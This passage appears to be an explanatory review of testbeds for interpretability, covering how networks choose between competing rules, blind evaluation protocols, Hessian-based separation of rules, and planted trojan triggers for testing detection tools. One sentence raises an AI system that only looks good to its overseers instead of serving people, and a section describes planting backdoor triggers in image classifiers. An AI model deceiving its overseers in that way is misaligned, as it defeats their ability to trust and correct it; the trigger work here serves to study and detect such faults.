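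The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random solutions seems to narrow with more data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, which let them estimate the typical accuracy of random solutions for larger training sets. For their basic network on handwritten digits, gradient descent was more accurate by 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images and by 13.5 with 600. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in the settings they analysed, random solutions generalize worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

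None of these comparisons used two rules that are equally accurate in-distribution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a predictive theory of out-of-distribution behaviour as an open problem, because existing results cover test data from the training distribution. The LLC may help predict which rule a network learns, but a low LLC doesn't make NESTED or EQUAL-COUNT the better rule on strings where they differ.

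The mix of rules in these testbeds is evidence against reading the formula literally. If networks trained on 200,000 strings learn one rule twice as often as the other, the formula implies that the two LLCs differ by only about 0.06. It would be surprising for two quite different algorithms to have such close LLCs. It seems more likely that a training run settles into a solution it can easily reach from its starting weights and rarely moves to the other.

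*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the LLC determines which of several solutions is statistically preferred, while the training process determines whether and when a network moves to it. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives theoretical support for a pull toward the preferred solution, finding that gradient descent with added noise drifts toward solutions with more freedom in their weights. A designer can reasonably use the LLC to predict which rule more networks in a population will learn, but not to calculate the proportion that will learn each rule.

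### A test on 10,000 networks

We can test the first part of this account on S4 and A4 × Z/2Z. The 10,000 networks had only about 4,000 weights each, and far more of them learned S4 than A4 × Z/2Z. If the theory is right, the S4 networks should have the lower LLC.

The researchers measured each network's LLC, training loss and weight norm (the overall size of its weights) at the end of training. The loss and weight norm represent a rival explanation, that training favours whichever internal mechanism achieves a low loss with small weights.

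All three measures were somewhat predictive, in the expected direction. Networks that learned S4 tended to have the lowest values. Those that learned A4 × Z/2Z tended to have a higher LLC and loss, though still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither group.

The LLC may not be the cause, because it was highly correlated with the training loss, and a preference for low loss alone could have produced the same pattern. The correlation surprised the researchers, who suspect it is specific to networks with one hidden layer trained on groups. Within a single training run, by contrast, the LLC often rises as the loss falls. The experiment therefore supports a preference for solutions that are simple in one of these senses, but doesn't identify which.

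The networks that learned neither group are harder to reconcile with Bayesian sampling. Most had a higher loss and a higher LLC than the successful networks, so both terms of the formula make them less likely, yet most training runs produced such networks. Many others had a low loss and a low LLC without matching either group. They may have learned some simple third rule, so a low LLC alone isn't evidence that a network follows one of the intended rules.

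The researchers also tracked the LLC during training on the larger pair, S5 and A5 × Z/2Z. Some of these networks showed grokking, meaning they reached high accuracy on unseen inputs long after fitting the training data. Whenever a network learned either group, its LLC dropped sharply as its accuracy on the rest of the table rose. In networks that learned neither, the LLC sometimes stayed high and sometimes fell. This fits Cullen and colleagues' description of grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a general one with a lower LLC.

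### When the choice becomes fixed

In the group experiments, every training step used the whole training set, so the initial weights were the only source of randomness. Strictly speaking, they determined which group a network would learn. But it makes little sense to say that a network has already settled on a rule if a tiny change early in training can still alter the outcome.

To find out when the outcome becomes stable, the researchers saved each network at regular intervals throughout training, added a small amount of random noise to the saved weights, resumed training from there, and checked how much the result changed. The outcome was not stable at the start, but it became stable well before the network's answers on the disagreement set showed which group it would learn.

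Sensitivity to noise didn't always decline steadily. One network began to move toward A5 × Z/2Z about 600 passes into training, then reversed and learned S5. Its sensitivity rose again around the time of the reversal.

A network can also lose a rule it has already learned if the training data changes. The researchers trained networks on a random sample of the S5 table until the networks had learned the whole table, then continued training them on only the pairs where the two groups agree. About 7% partly lost S5, although they still answered all of those pairs correctly, and a few later recovered it. When the experiment started from A5 × Z/2Z instead, 8% partly lost that rule. So the stability seen in the ordinary runs depends on how a network arrived at its solution.

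### Choosing strings that favour one rule

Since the LLC depends on the training data, a researcher could try to change which rule networks learn by raising the LLC of the rule she doesn't want. Wang and Murfet did this by measuring susceptibilities. A string's susceptibility is an estimate of how a solution's LLC would change if that string became slightly more common in the training data. For a string $x$, they calculate

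$$\chi_x = -\text{Cov}\left(L(w) - L(w^*),\ \ell_x(w) - L(w)\right),$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all strings, $\ell_x$ is the loss on $x$, and the covariance is over weights $w$ sampled near the solution. The value is positive if the loss on $x$ tends to be relatively high at weights where the overall loss is still low. Adding such a string penalizes changes to the weights that the other strings would tolerate.

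The same string can have a different susceptibility at each solution. What matters for choosing between the rules is the gap,

$$\chi_x^{\text{EQUAL-COUNT}} - \chi_x^{\text{NESTED}}.$$

Adding strings with a large positive gap should raise the LLC of EQUAL-COUNT relative to that of NESTED, and so produce more NESTED networks. Strings with a large negative gap should do the opposite.

Wang and Murfet started with 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained and measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 random training strings. To represent NESTED they averaged the three networks with the highest OOD accuracy, all about 91%. To represent EQUAL-COUNT they averaged the three with the lowest, which were 11.1%, 0.1% and 0%. They then looked at the strings with the largest gaps and found the two kinds of near miss described earlier:

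- "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", had high susceptibilities in the NESTED networks, so adding them should favour EQUAL-COUNT.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as ")))(()", had gaps in the other direction, so adding them should favour NESTED.

For the second choice, the most extreme strings in that direction were accepted ones with no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used rejected strings that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe.

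They generated more strings of each type and used them to replace ordinary rejected strings. The first modified dataset has two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. The second has four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings, or about 76,000. They report removing 67,100 strings to make room. This may be a misprint for 76,100, since otherwise the data would contain about 9,000 more rejected than accepted strings. Almost nested strings rose from about 0.5% of the rejected strings to more than a third, and almost equal strings rose from about 4% to most of them.

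### What the added strings did

Wang and Murfet checked the effect on the LLC with 15 existing networks, then trained 100 new ones on each dataset, using ten seeds for the weights and ten data orders. An OOD accuracy of 0 means the network follows EQUAL-COUNT, and an accuracy of 1 means it follows NESTED.

| Training data | LLC of NESTED networks | LLC of EQUAL-COUNT networks | Mean OOD accuracy of new networks |
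|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | rose substantially | hardly changed | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | fell substantially | fell slightly | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings worked as predicted. They raised the LLC only where they should have, and all 100 new networks learned EQUAL-COUNT.

The almost equal strings also shifted the population toward NESTED, as intended. Wang and Murfet had chosen these strings to make EQUAL-COUNT more complex, but the LLC fell for both rules, and it fell more for NESTED. The difference still moved in NESTED's favour, as the formula requires. They suggest that the method failed to predict the details because it assumes very small changes to the data, and they attribute the weaker effect of these strings to how common such strings already were.

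Wang and Murfet regard the results as further evidence that gradient descent follows Bayesian preferences. The evidence is moderately strong. The two kinds of near misses pushed the population in opposite directions, which a general effect of adding many hard strings would not explain. But Wang and Murfet tried only one amount of each kind and had no comparison group with near misses chosen in some other way. Someone who thought about how a network might count parentheses could perhaps have picked equally effective strings without measuring susceptibilities.

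A second experiment in the same paper doesn't involve competing rules. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens (short pieces of text) most closely tied to an induction circuit in a small language model. This circuit continues a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. When they gave those tokens no weight in training, the circuit barely formed. When they gave them two or four times the usual weight, it formed earlier. Measuring the susceptibilities needed for this took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

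### Adjusting the mix in a testbed

With this method, a designer can change how often networks learn each rule without training on any disagreement examples. If a pilot run gives 30% NESTED networks and she wants about half, she can add almost equal strings. If it gives too many NESTED networks, she can add almost nested strings. Adding fewer strings would presumably have a smaller effect, but she would have to test this. She can reuse Wang and Murfet's two types of string without measuring susceptibilities herself, at least for similar networks.

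For a new pair of rules, a researcher first needs a few networks that have learned each rule, and the disagreement set to identify them. These requirements are easy to meet in a testbed but would be a serious obstacle with a large model.

The researcher should also train every network on the same modified dataset. Otherwise an interpretability method could tell EQUAL-COUNT networks from NESTED ones by detecting which kind of near miss each was trained on.

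## Testing whether a method can tell which rule a network learned

A population in which some networks follow NESTED and others follow EQUAL-COUNT can be used to test an interpretability method. A researcher trains the networks and keeps a record of which rule each one follows, and an analyst applies the method without seeing the record. One person can do both jobs if they don't look at the record while applying the method.

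1. The researcher runs every network on the disagreement set and records which rule it follows. She then splits the population into development networks and test networks.
2. The analyst develops the method on the development networks, whose rules she may know, and fixes every threshold.
3. She receives the weights of the test networks and a supply of ID inputs. She can run the networks on these inputs, look inside and ablate whatever she likes, but she gets no disagreement strings.
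4. For each test network, she commits to an answer (NESTED, EQUAL-COUNT or neither) and to a number for how strongly the method favours NESTED.
5. The researcher marks the answers against the key and puts several baselines through the same marking.

In a more demanding version, the analyst submits a short program that labels any string, and the researcher compares its labels with the network's on the disagreement set. The researcher can then credit an analyst who finds a third rule, such as the combination of equal numbers and an opening first symbol that the FIRST-SYMBOL networks computed.

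### How a method can pass without telling the rules apart

If 30 of 100 test networks follow NESTED and the rest follow EQUAL-COUNT, an analyst who always answers EQUAL-COUNT is right 70% of the time. The researcher should therefore report the accuracy of the best constant answer next to the method's accuracy. She can also use a measure that can't be raised by always guessing the more common rule, such as AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the method gives a higher number to a randomly chosen NESTED network than to a randomly chosen EQUAL-COUNT network, with ties counting as half. A constant answer gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

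A method can also detect the training settings instead of the rule. The number of layers is an obvious example. Weight decay is less obvious, but it shrinks weights throughout the network, which affects many measurements. As a baseline, the researcher can train a simple classifier to predict the rule from only the depth, width and weight decay. If it does as well as the method, the researcher needs to compare networks that share all their settings and differ only in their seeds.

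The third problem is tuning on the test networks. Suppose an analyst tries 20 unrelated, worthless measurements on 30 networks split evenly between the rules. Each measurement has about a 5% chance of getting 20 or more networks right, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The analyst can catch this by testing the chosen measurement on new networks. If there are too few networks to set some aside, she can shuffle the rule labels among them and repeat the entire search, including the choice of thresholds, to see what score searching alone can achieve.

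Untrained networks are another control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attribution methods, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses of its brain scan found regions that predicted social emotions. A researcher can include a few untrained networks in the test set. If the analyst reports that one of them follows NESTED, the method is finding structure that training didn't put there.

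### Heads that track nesting violations

Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind using the attention heads of their 270 parentheses networks. At each position in the input, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among that position and the earlier ones, and gathers information from each in proportion to the attention it gets. These networks give their label at an end marker after the last parenthesis, so the researchers looked at how each head divides its attention over the string from that marker.

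They were looking for signs of the running count that NESTED needs. A violation is a position $j$ by which closing parentheses outnumber opening ones, so $o(j) < c(j)$. Properly nested strings have no violations, and every string in the disagreement set has at least one. If $a(j)$ is the attention from the end marker to position $j$, a head favours violations on a string when some threshold $t > 0$ separates the two kinds of position exactly:

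$$a(j) \ge t \quad \text{if and only if} \quad o(j) < c(j).$$

A head favours non-violations when the same condition holds with $o(j) \ge c(j)$ on the right. In either case, the head tracks violations on that string.

In the rejected string "))((((", the first three positions are violations and the last three are not. A head that gives the six positions attention of 0.20, 0.25, 0.18, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 tracks violations, because a threshold of 0.15 separates the first three from the rest. If the last position received 0.19 instead, no threshold would separate the two groups, and the string would count against the head.

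Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Only rejected strings can contain both in the in-distribution data, so the accepted half of that data doesn't affect whether a head meets the definition.

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A violation-detecting head consistently favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations when the last symbol is a violation, and non-violations otherwise. On "())))(", which ends in a violation, both types attend to the last four positions. On "))((((", which doesn't, a violation-detecting head attends to the first three positions and a sign-matching head to the last three.

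Among networks with at least one hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, 8% had both and 2% had neither. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, so one-layer networks had none. This is consistent with their failure to learn NESTED, but it doesn't show that the missing heads caused it.

### How well the heads predicted the rule

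For the 180 networks with two or three layers, Li and colleagues predicted NESTED whenever a network had a hierarchical head on ID data. They counted the prediction as correct if the network rejected more than half of the disagreement set. Precision was 0.96, so 96% of the networks with such a head rejected more than half of the set. Recall was 0.68, so about a third of the networks that leaned toward NESTED had no such head. Earlier theoretical work showed that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, which may be what the networks without a hierarchical head do.

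This predictor did worse when the researchers instead identified hierarchical heads by their behaviour on the left-out strings (the disagreement set). Precision was 0.94, and recall dropped to 0.53.

They also ran a held-out evaluation with the baselines such a test needs. One baseline was a classifier that used only depth, width and weight decay. Another was a random forest given five simple attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. None of the five refers to nesting. For this evaluation, a network counted as NESTED if it lay in the NESTED region of their clustering plot.

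| Predictor | AUROC, random split of the networks | AUROC, unseen depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID data | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the first column, the researchers repeatedly fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. The predictor that used training settings did best, so on this evidence alone an analyst would not have needed to look inside the networks. A third of the networks had only one layer, and those are easy for all three predictors.

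For the second column, they held out all 30 networks that shared a depth and a weight decay and fitted the predictors on the others. The settings then did little better than chance, which was almost inevitable because the only setting that still varied within a held-out group was the number of heads per layer, and that hardly affects the rule. The head rule's 0.73 is more informative because it measures how well the head rule separates networks that mostly differ only in their seeds, and it is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

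The random forest's results make the head rule harder to interpret, because the forest did at least as well without using the concept of a violation. The internals do carry information about which rule a network learned, but tracking violations may not be the part that matters. The two predictors may also overlap, since a head that tracks violations will probably have unusual attention statistics. A stricter test would fix the definition of a hierarchical head, including the 80% threshold, before training a new population of networks.

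### The same test on English questions

The second population consisted of 79 language models that turn statements into questions, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. In every training example, the main-clause auxiliary was also the first one, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". The models shared an architecture and training recipe and differed essentially only in their seeds, so the problem with settings did not arise. All 79 performed perfectly in-distribution.

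Li and colleagues looked for an attention head that finds the main auxiliary. They counted a head if it was in one of the first three layers and if, on at least 80% of ID sentences, it placed more than 0.2 of its attention on the main-clause auxiliary just before the model began the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The researchers varied the 80% and 0.2 cutoffs widely, and models with such a head always had higher average OOD accuracy than models without one, usually by a statistically significant margin.

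As a predictor of the main-clause rule, the head had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, which the researchers combine into an F1 score (a kind of average of the two) of 0.80. Answering "main clause" for every model would give the same F1 score. The figures imply that 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule, including 45 of the 59 that were flagged, so the constant answer would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. The head rule gets 57 of the 79 models right, and the constant answer gets 53.

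AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't reward giving the same answer every time. The head reached an AUROC of 0.76 in cross-validation and the five attention statistics reached 0.72, so the head predicts the rule here, but only modestly well.

### What happened when the attention patterns were removed

A head that predicts NESTED might help to compute it, or it might only tend to appear in the same networks. To find out, Li and colleagues forced every head in a parentheses network to attend equally to all earlier positions. This erases any violation-tracking pattern without changing the rest of the network. They changed all the heads at once so that every network got the same treatment, whichever heads it had.

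Networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer disagreement strings afterwards, as expected if those heads help implement NESTED. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Both types of head predicted NESTED about equally well, but the violation-detecting heads supported the rule while the sign-matching heads worked against it. The researchers found the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the dataset.

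This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the disagreement set. When they classify heads by their attention on ID strings instead, ablating either type tends to lower OOD accuracy. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ID strings switched to favouring violations on the disagreement set. An analyst who follows the protocol sees only the ID behaviour, so she couldn't have predicted which heads were lowering OOD accuracy.

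The same ablation barely affected ID accuracy, which fell by 0.6% on average. Across networks, its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on ID strings but not on OOD strings. Such a backup could be very simple. A head with uniform attention averages over the whole string, which is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and that comparison labels every ID string correctly.

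An analyst who ablated the attention patterns and tested only on in-distribution strings would probably have concluded that the patterns didn't matter. Finding no effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, unless the network's output on the test inputs would depend on that mechanism.

It is unclear why sign-matching heads exist. Li and colleagues suspect that the FIRST-SYMBOL check is left over from early training, but they doubt that the heads are, because the heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay. They suggest that the heads are either side effects of learning NESTED or mechanisms that malfunction on OOD strings.

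In the English models, ablating the main-auxiliary heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy perfect. The heads predicted which rule a model had learned without helping or hindering its use of that rule. The researchers therefore treat the reversal in the parentheses networks as proof that a reversal can happen, and they don't claim that it is common.

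### Should a method predict behaviour or identify causes?

Li and colleagues conclude from these results that interpretability should aim to predict what a model will do on unseen inputs, and that an explanation can succeed at this even if it misdescribes the mechanism. They call this position instrumentalist, after the view in the philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations.

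The paper's best argument for using correlations is practical, since someone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know where it will fail, and a dependable correlate is enough for that. Other sciences also use correlations, as when geneticists linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers. Direct intervention can mislead too. The paper cites a case in which the gene-editing tool CRISPR activated a tumour suppressor, so experimenters unintentionally selected cells in which the suppressor's response was defective. The in-distribution version of the paper's own ablations also gave a misleading answer, while the correlation didn't.

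*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for causal evidence. It sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Claims that two things occur together are on the lowest rung, claims about what happens when someone changes one of them are on the next, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case are on the highest. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. On this view, the head study shows that attention patterns predict NESTED in a certain population, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone altered the heads.

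Their argument also applies to prediction. A signal inside a model may predict an output because it produces that output, or because some earlier part of the model produces both. In the second case, the signal can stop predicting the output as soon as conditions change. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that read a concept from a model's activity very accurately, even though changing the activity in the same direction doesn't reliably change the behaviour. They think researchers can use a causal analysis to predict when a finding will transfer, whereas they have to check a correlation again in each new setting. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in language models, where features with a known causal role were the better predictors of errors on shifted inputs.

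The two sides disagree more about what to do next than about the parentheses results. The misleading ablation is stronger evidence against testing on ID strings than against causal explanation, because the same ablation revealed what the heads were doing once the researchers ran it on the disagreement set. In a testbed, it is easy to overlook that the researchers needed many networks whose rules they already knew to establish the correlation. An analyst with only one network can still intervene on it, but she can't compute a correlation.

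The test described here should score the analyst's predictions, since the answer key covers only behaviour. If the analyst also claims that a particular head implements the rule, the researcher should score that claim separately by ablating the head and running the network on disagreement strings. The separate score matters most to someone who wants to change a network. For example, deleting a sign-matching head to weaken NESTED would probably strengthen it instead.

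### Separating two rules inside one network

The 2023 post *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* tried to find the parts of a network responsible for each of two rules and to disable one without harming the other, a more ambitious goal than naming a rule. The network was a small image classifier trained on blends of handwritten digits and abstract patterns. Each pattern was a random six-by-six grid, enlarged to the size of the digit images and assigned a random label from 0 to 9.

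The method uses the curvature of the loss. Changing a trained network's weights raises the loss steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its top eigenvectors are the steepest directions. For a network with 100,000 weights, the full matrix would have ten billion entries. *Recipe Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models* explains how to find the top eigenvectors without building the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which standard software can do.

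The authors computed top eigenvectors separately for the loss on pure digits and the loss on pure patterns. To disable the digit rule and keep the pattern rule, they changed the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = t\,(I - V^{\top}V)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a steep direction for the digit loss, the rows of $V$ are the steep directions for the pattern loss, and $t$ sets the size of the change. The expression in brackets removes any part of $v$ that would also affect the patterns.

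For example, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, with pattern loss $10w_1^2$ and digit loss $10(0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2)^2$. The steep direction is $(1, 0)$ for patterns and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for digits. Subtracting the part of the digit direction that lies along the pattern direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$. A step of size $t = 2$ along this vector moves the weights to $(0, 1.6)$, where the digit loss is about 16 and the pattern loss is still zero. If both losses had the same steep direction, the subtraction would leave nothing and the method couldn't separate them.

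In the image classifier, enough remained after the subtraction to raise the loss on the targeted rule while the loss on the other stayed low, whichever rule was targeted. The authors conclude that the network implemented the two rules in largely independent parts, at least along the steepest directions. However, this network had extra training on the separate images, which may have made the parts more distinct. The authors report from quick observations that a network trained only on blends behaved similarly.

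This version of the method would not be eligible for the exam because it needs the pure images, which lie outside the blended training data and reveal how the network treats each rule on its own. The authors also tried to do without them by supplying only the patterns and searching for the digit rule. The method worked reasonably well, though less well than with both.

When neither set was supplied, they reported success only on a different task, modular addition. Small networks can solve it by placing numbers around several circles at once, each corresponding to a different frequency. They pushed the weights away from the solution along Hessian directions. After 10 units of movement, all four circles they displayed were still recognizable. After 15, one had collapsed, which let them extract the part of the network behind it. These circles are parallel components of one algorithm, so the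 experiment didn't separate two rules that disagree. They describe their results on the digit and pattern images as promising but not definitive.

The researchers failed many times before getting this version to work, and they expected it to be the part least likely to carry over to large models. Scaling it would also be difficult because, by their rough estimate, the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights. They postponed the full description to a later post, and a commenter asked whether it had ever been published.

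Later work gives some reason to keep looking at curvature. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that different top eigenvectors of the Hessian encode different sections of the border between a classifier's labels, and that more complex borders need more of them. If NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT produce different borders, the Hessian might distinguish them. But an analyst can compute the Hessian only from ID strings, which both rules label the same way, so this possibility would need testing on a population of networks.

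Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied an approximation of curvature that takes less compute to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They were separating memorized text from more general abilities, not separating two general rules. Each memorized passage had its own steep direction, so after averaging over many passages, the directions used for memorization were flatter than those used for all inputs. Removing the flat directions suppressed recitation of memorized text but also damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. A rule that matters for only a few inputs might likewise be missing from the top eigenvectors.

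### Why not simply run the left-out inputs?

The researcher can tell which rule a testbed network learned without an interpretability method, by running the network on strings where the two rules disagree and reading the labels. She does this to get an answer key, which she needs to find out how far to trust the method where no key exists.

The objection is stronger for real models. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut and can construct inputs that would expose it should run those inputs first, since this takes less work and is more reliable than any method described above. Even random inputs can be enough. About 12% of random strings of length 40 belong to the disagreement set, so an ordinary sample would soon show whether a network accepts strings that aren't nested.

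Interpretability becomes useful when inputs that separate the two rules are hard to find or to label. Huang and colleagues point out that behavioural tests of a language model usually can't be comprehensive because there are too many possible inputs. Two rules might differ on one input in a billion, or only in situations that nobody has thought of. In the 2023 post's example, an AI system either serves people's interests or only looks good to its overseers. Those two rules differ on inputs where the overseers can't tell good actions from bad, so running the system on them would not show which rule it learned.

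The existing tests don't meet this standard. Li and colleagues defined hierarchical heads using the formula for NESTED, so they had to know the rule before looking for it. Their random forest didn't use the formula, but they trained it on 150 networks whose OOD behaviour they had already measured. Someone who didn't suspect a second rule could not have discovered it with either method. To test whether a method can reveal an unsuspected rule, the researcher would have to hide the rules as well as the disagreement set. For instance, the analyst could develop a method on several pairs of rules and then apply it to networks trained on a new, undisclosed pair.

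## Other ways to know the right answer: planted features, hidden labelling rules and hand-built networks

In a two-rule testbed, the researcher knows the data and the network's behaviour, but not its mechanism, the steps it takes to produce its labels. Researchers have also tested interpretability methods by planting a feature in the training data, by labelling the data with a secret rule, and by building the network themselves. They know the mechanism only when they build the network themselves, but this makes the network less realistic.

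### Planted triggers

A researcher can plant a feature by altering a small part of the training data so that the network learns a connection she has chosen. Security researchers call the result a trojan. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a certain trigger, which makes it give an unexpected output. Researchers can then test whether an interpretability method helps someone find the trigger.

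Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used three types:

- For a patch trigger, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into about one training image in 3,000 and changed the label to "bullfrog". They varied the patch's position and colours and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect sharp edges.
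- For a style trigger, they redrew about one image in 3,000 in a certain texture, such as elephant skin, and changed the label.
- For a natural trigger, they found photographs that already contained an object, such as a fork, and relabelled them as cicadas.

Some triggers worked on only one class. For example, adding a strawberry patch to an image of a red wolf made the network classify it as a goose. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added strawberries to images of other classes without changing their labels.

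They then inserted the triggers into new images to see how often the network gave the planted label. The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the natural triggers 31% to 43%. These rates are the part of the right answer that is known for certain. Unlike in a two-rule testbed, a network that ignores the planted feature gets the training examples that contain it wrong. The researcher therefore chooses what the network learns, but still doesn't know how it detects the trigger.

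Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on the patch triggers. They gave each method images that contained the patch and measured how well its scores matched the patch's location. For comparison they used an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than it on average. Occlusion may have suited this test, since the patches covered about 8% of the image and the method is known to work poorly on features that are much smaller or larger.

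Someone looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have images that contain it. Feature-synthesis tools don't need such images, because they construct an image from scratch that makes the network give a chosen label. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones. For each tool, they showed 100 people a set of images it had made for each trigger and asked which of eight candidates the images resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People were right 47% of the time with the best tool and 49% with the images from all nine tools together.

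Success rates for individual triggers varied widely around the average. With the best tool, 98% of people identified the fork, but only 1% identified a style based on jaguar fur. A score that far below chance means that the images pointed people to a wrong answer.

The researchers also tried CLIP, a model that matches images with images or text, as a cheaper, automatic judge. The three tools that helped people most, with averages of 47%, 42% and 39%, received CLIP's three lowest scores, between 6% and 9%, so a designer who relied on CLIP would have discarded them.

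Finding a planted trigger in this benchmark is probably easier than finding a real fault. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers as especially strong associations. Participants also had a list of eight candidates that included the right one, and nobody has such a list for an unfamiliar network.

### Cues that people can miss

A planted feature can also be a mild correlation that shifts the network's output without determining it. In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) made a program that generates images with such features for studies with human participants. They avoided photographs because people bring their own knowledge to photographs. In an earlier study that used pictures of horses, some participants started reasoning about riding equipment.

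The images show two invented animals, each made of eight blocks. Four blocks form a spine, and the other four form a pair of arms at each end. In "Stretchy", both pairs of arms point outwards, and in "Peaky", one pair sits further in. The program varies the background and the animal's colour, rotation, posture and block shape. To plant a bias, the researcher makes one of these features depend on the class, for example by making Peaky blue more often than Stretchy.

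The arm positions of the two animals overlap slightly, so arm position alone can't always identify the animal. A classifier gains accuracy by also using the planted colour cue. A researcher can check whether the network uses colour by generating the same animal in a different colour.

Schuessler and colleagues planted a colour bias and a rotation bias and asked 30 people what the network relied on. The participants saw a grid of images sorted by the network's output, with no other explanation. Of these participants, 83% noticed arm position, 43% the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most also rejected the features that didn't matter.

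The study set a baseline for interpretability methods but didn't test one. A method is useful here only if it helps more people find the biases than looking at sorted examples does. The baseline is rough, because with 30 participants a result of 43% is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 61%. Anyone testing a method on these images should therefore run a new comparison group.

### A secret rule for handwritten digits

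Participants looking for a trigger or a bias already know what kind of thing to look for. In 2023, Casper set a challenge in which the labelling rule was secret. He took a standard collection of handwritten digits, invented a rule that labelled about half of them 0 and the rest 1, and trained a small image network on them. The network labelled 95.58% of the test images correctly. He published the network and asked contestants to find the rule and give evidence of how the network implements it. They had the images without their labels and a few hints, including that the rule could be stated in one sentence and that one particular image, a handwritten 1, might help.

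The solvers worked backwards from the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons.

1. They reduced each image's 200 values to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The plotted images formed a V. Images with the label 0 lay near the corner, and images with the label 1 lay along the two arms, which suggested that two different kinds of image receive the label 1.
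2. For every neuron, they generated an input that activates it strongly. Most of the clear results looked either like a 1 or like the photographic negative of a 1. The two types of neuron matched the two arms.
3. They added the clue image to the plot, and it lay at the far end of one arm. The most extreme image in the other arm was a 0, which didn't help. They then tried the negative of the clue, and it matched the direction of that arm.
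4. By trial and error, they found a formula that separated the two labels.

The formula gives each image a score,

$$s(x) = \sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the image and $c_i$ is the brightness of the same pixel in the clue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bright pixels on the stroke of the 1 raise the score, and bright pixels elsewhere lower it. An image gets the label 0 if its score is between −17,305 and −7,762, and the label 1 otherwise. In words, an image gets the label 1 if it is clearly similar to the clue or clearly similar to its negative. The words are looser than the formula, since a completely black image scores 0 and therefore gets the label 1 without resembling either.

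To test their account of the mechanism, the solvers sorted the neurons into 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. They first ablated the detectors by setting them to zero, but almost every image then received the label 1, because the resting contribution of the negative detectors is below zero. When they instead set each neuron to its lowest value in the dataset, the results fitted their account. Ablating the 31 negative detectors reduced accuracy to chance on images that resemble the negative and hardly affected the others, and ablating the 48 detectors of the 1 did the reverse.

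In their strictest test, they replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on a different image that is equivalent under their account. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper confirmed that they had found the rule.

This is good evidence that people can recover an undisclosed rule from a small network. The two-rule tests on parentheses and English questions didn't cover this. But the challenge used only one network and included a clue that contained half of the answer. To measure how often a method succeeds, a researcher would need many secret rules and several networks for each.

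### What the data allows and what the network does

The solvers' formula gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of the images. They could hardly have expected closer agreement, because the network mislabels about one test image in 23. On those images it computes something other than Casper's rule, and the answer key doesn't describe what it computes instead.

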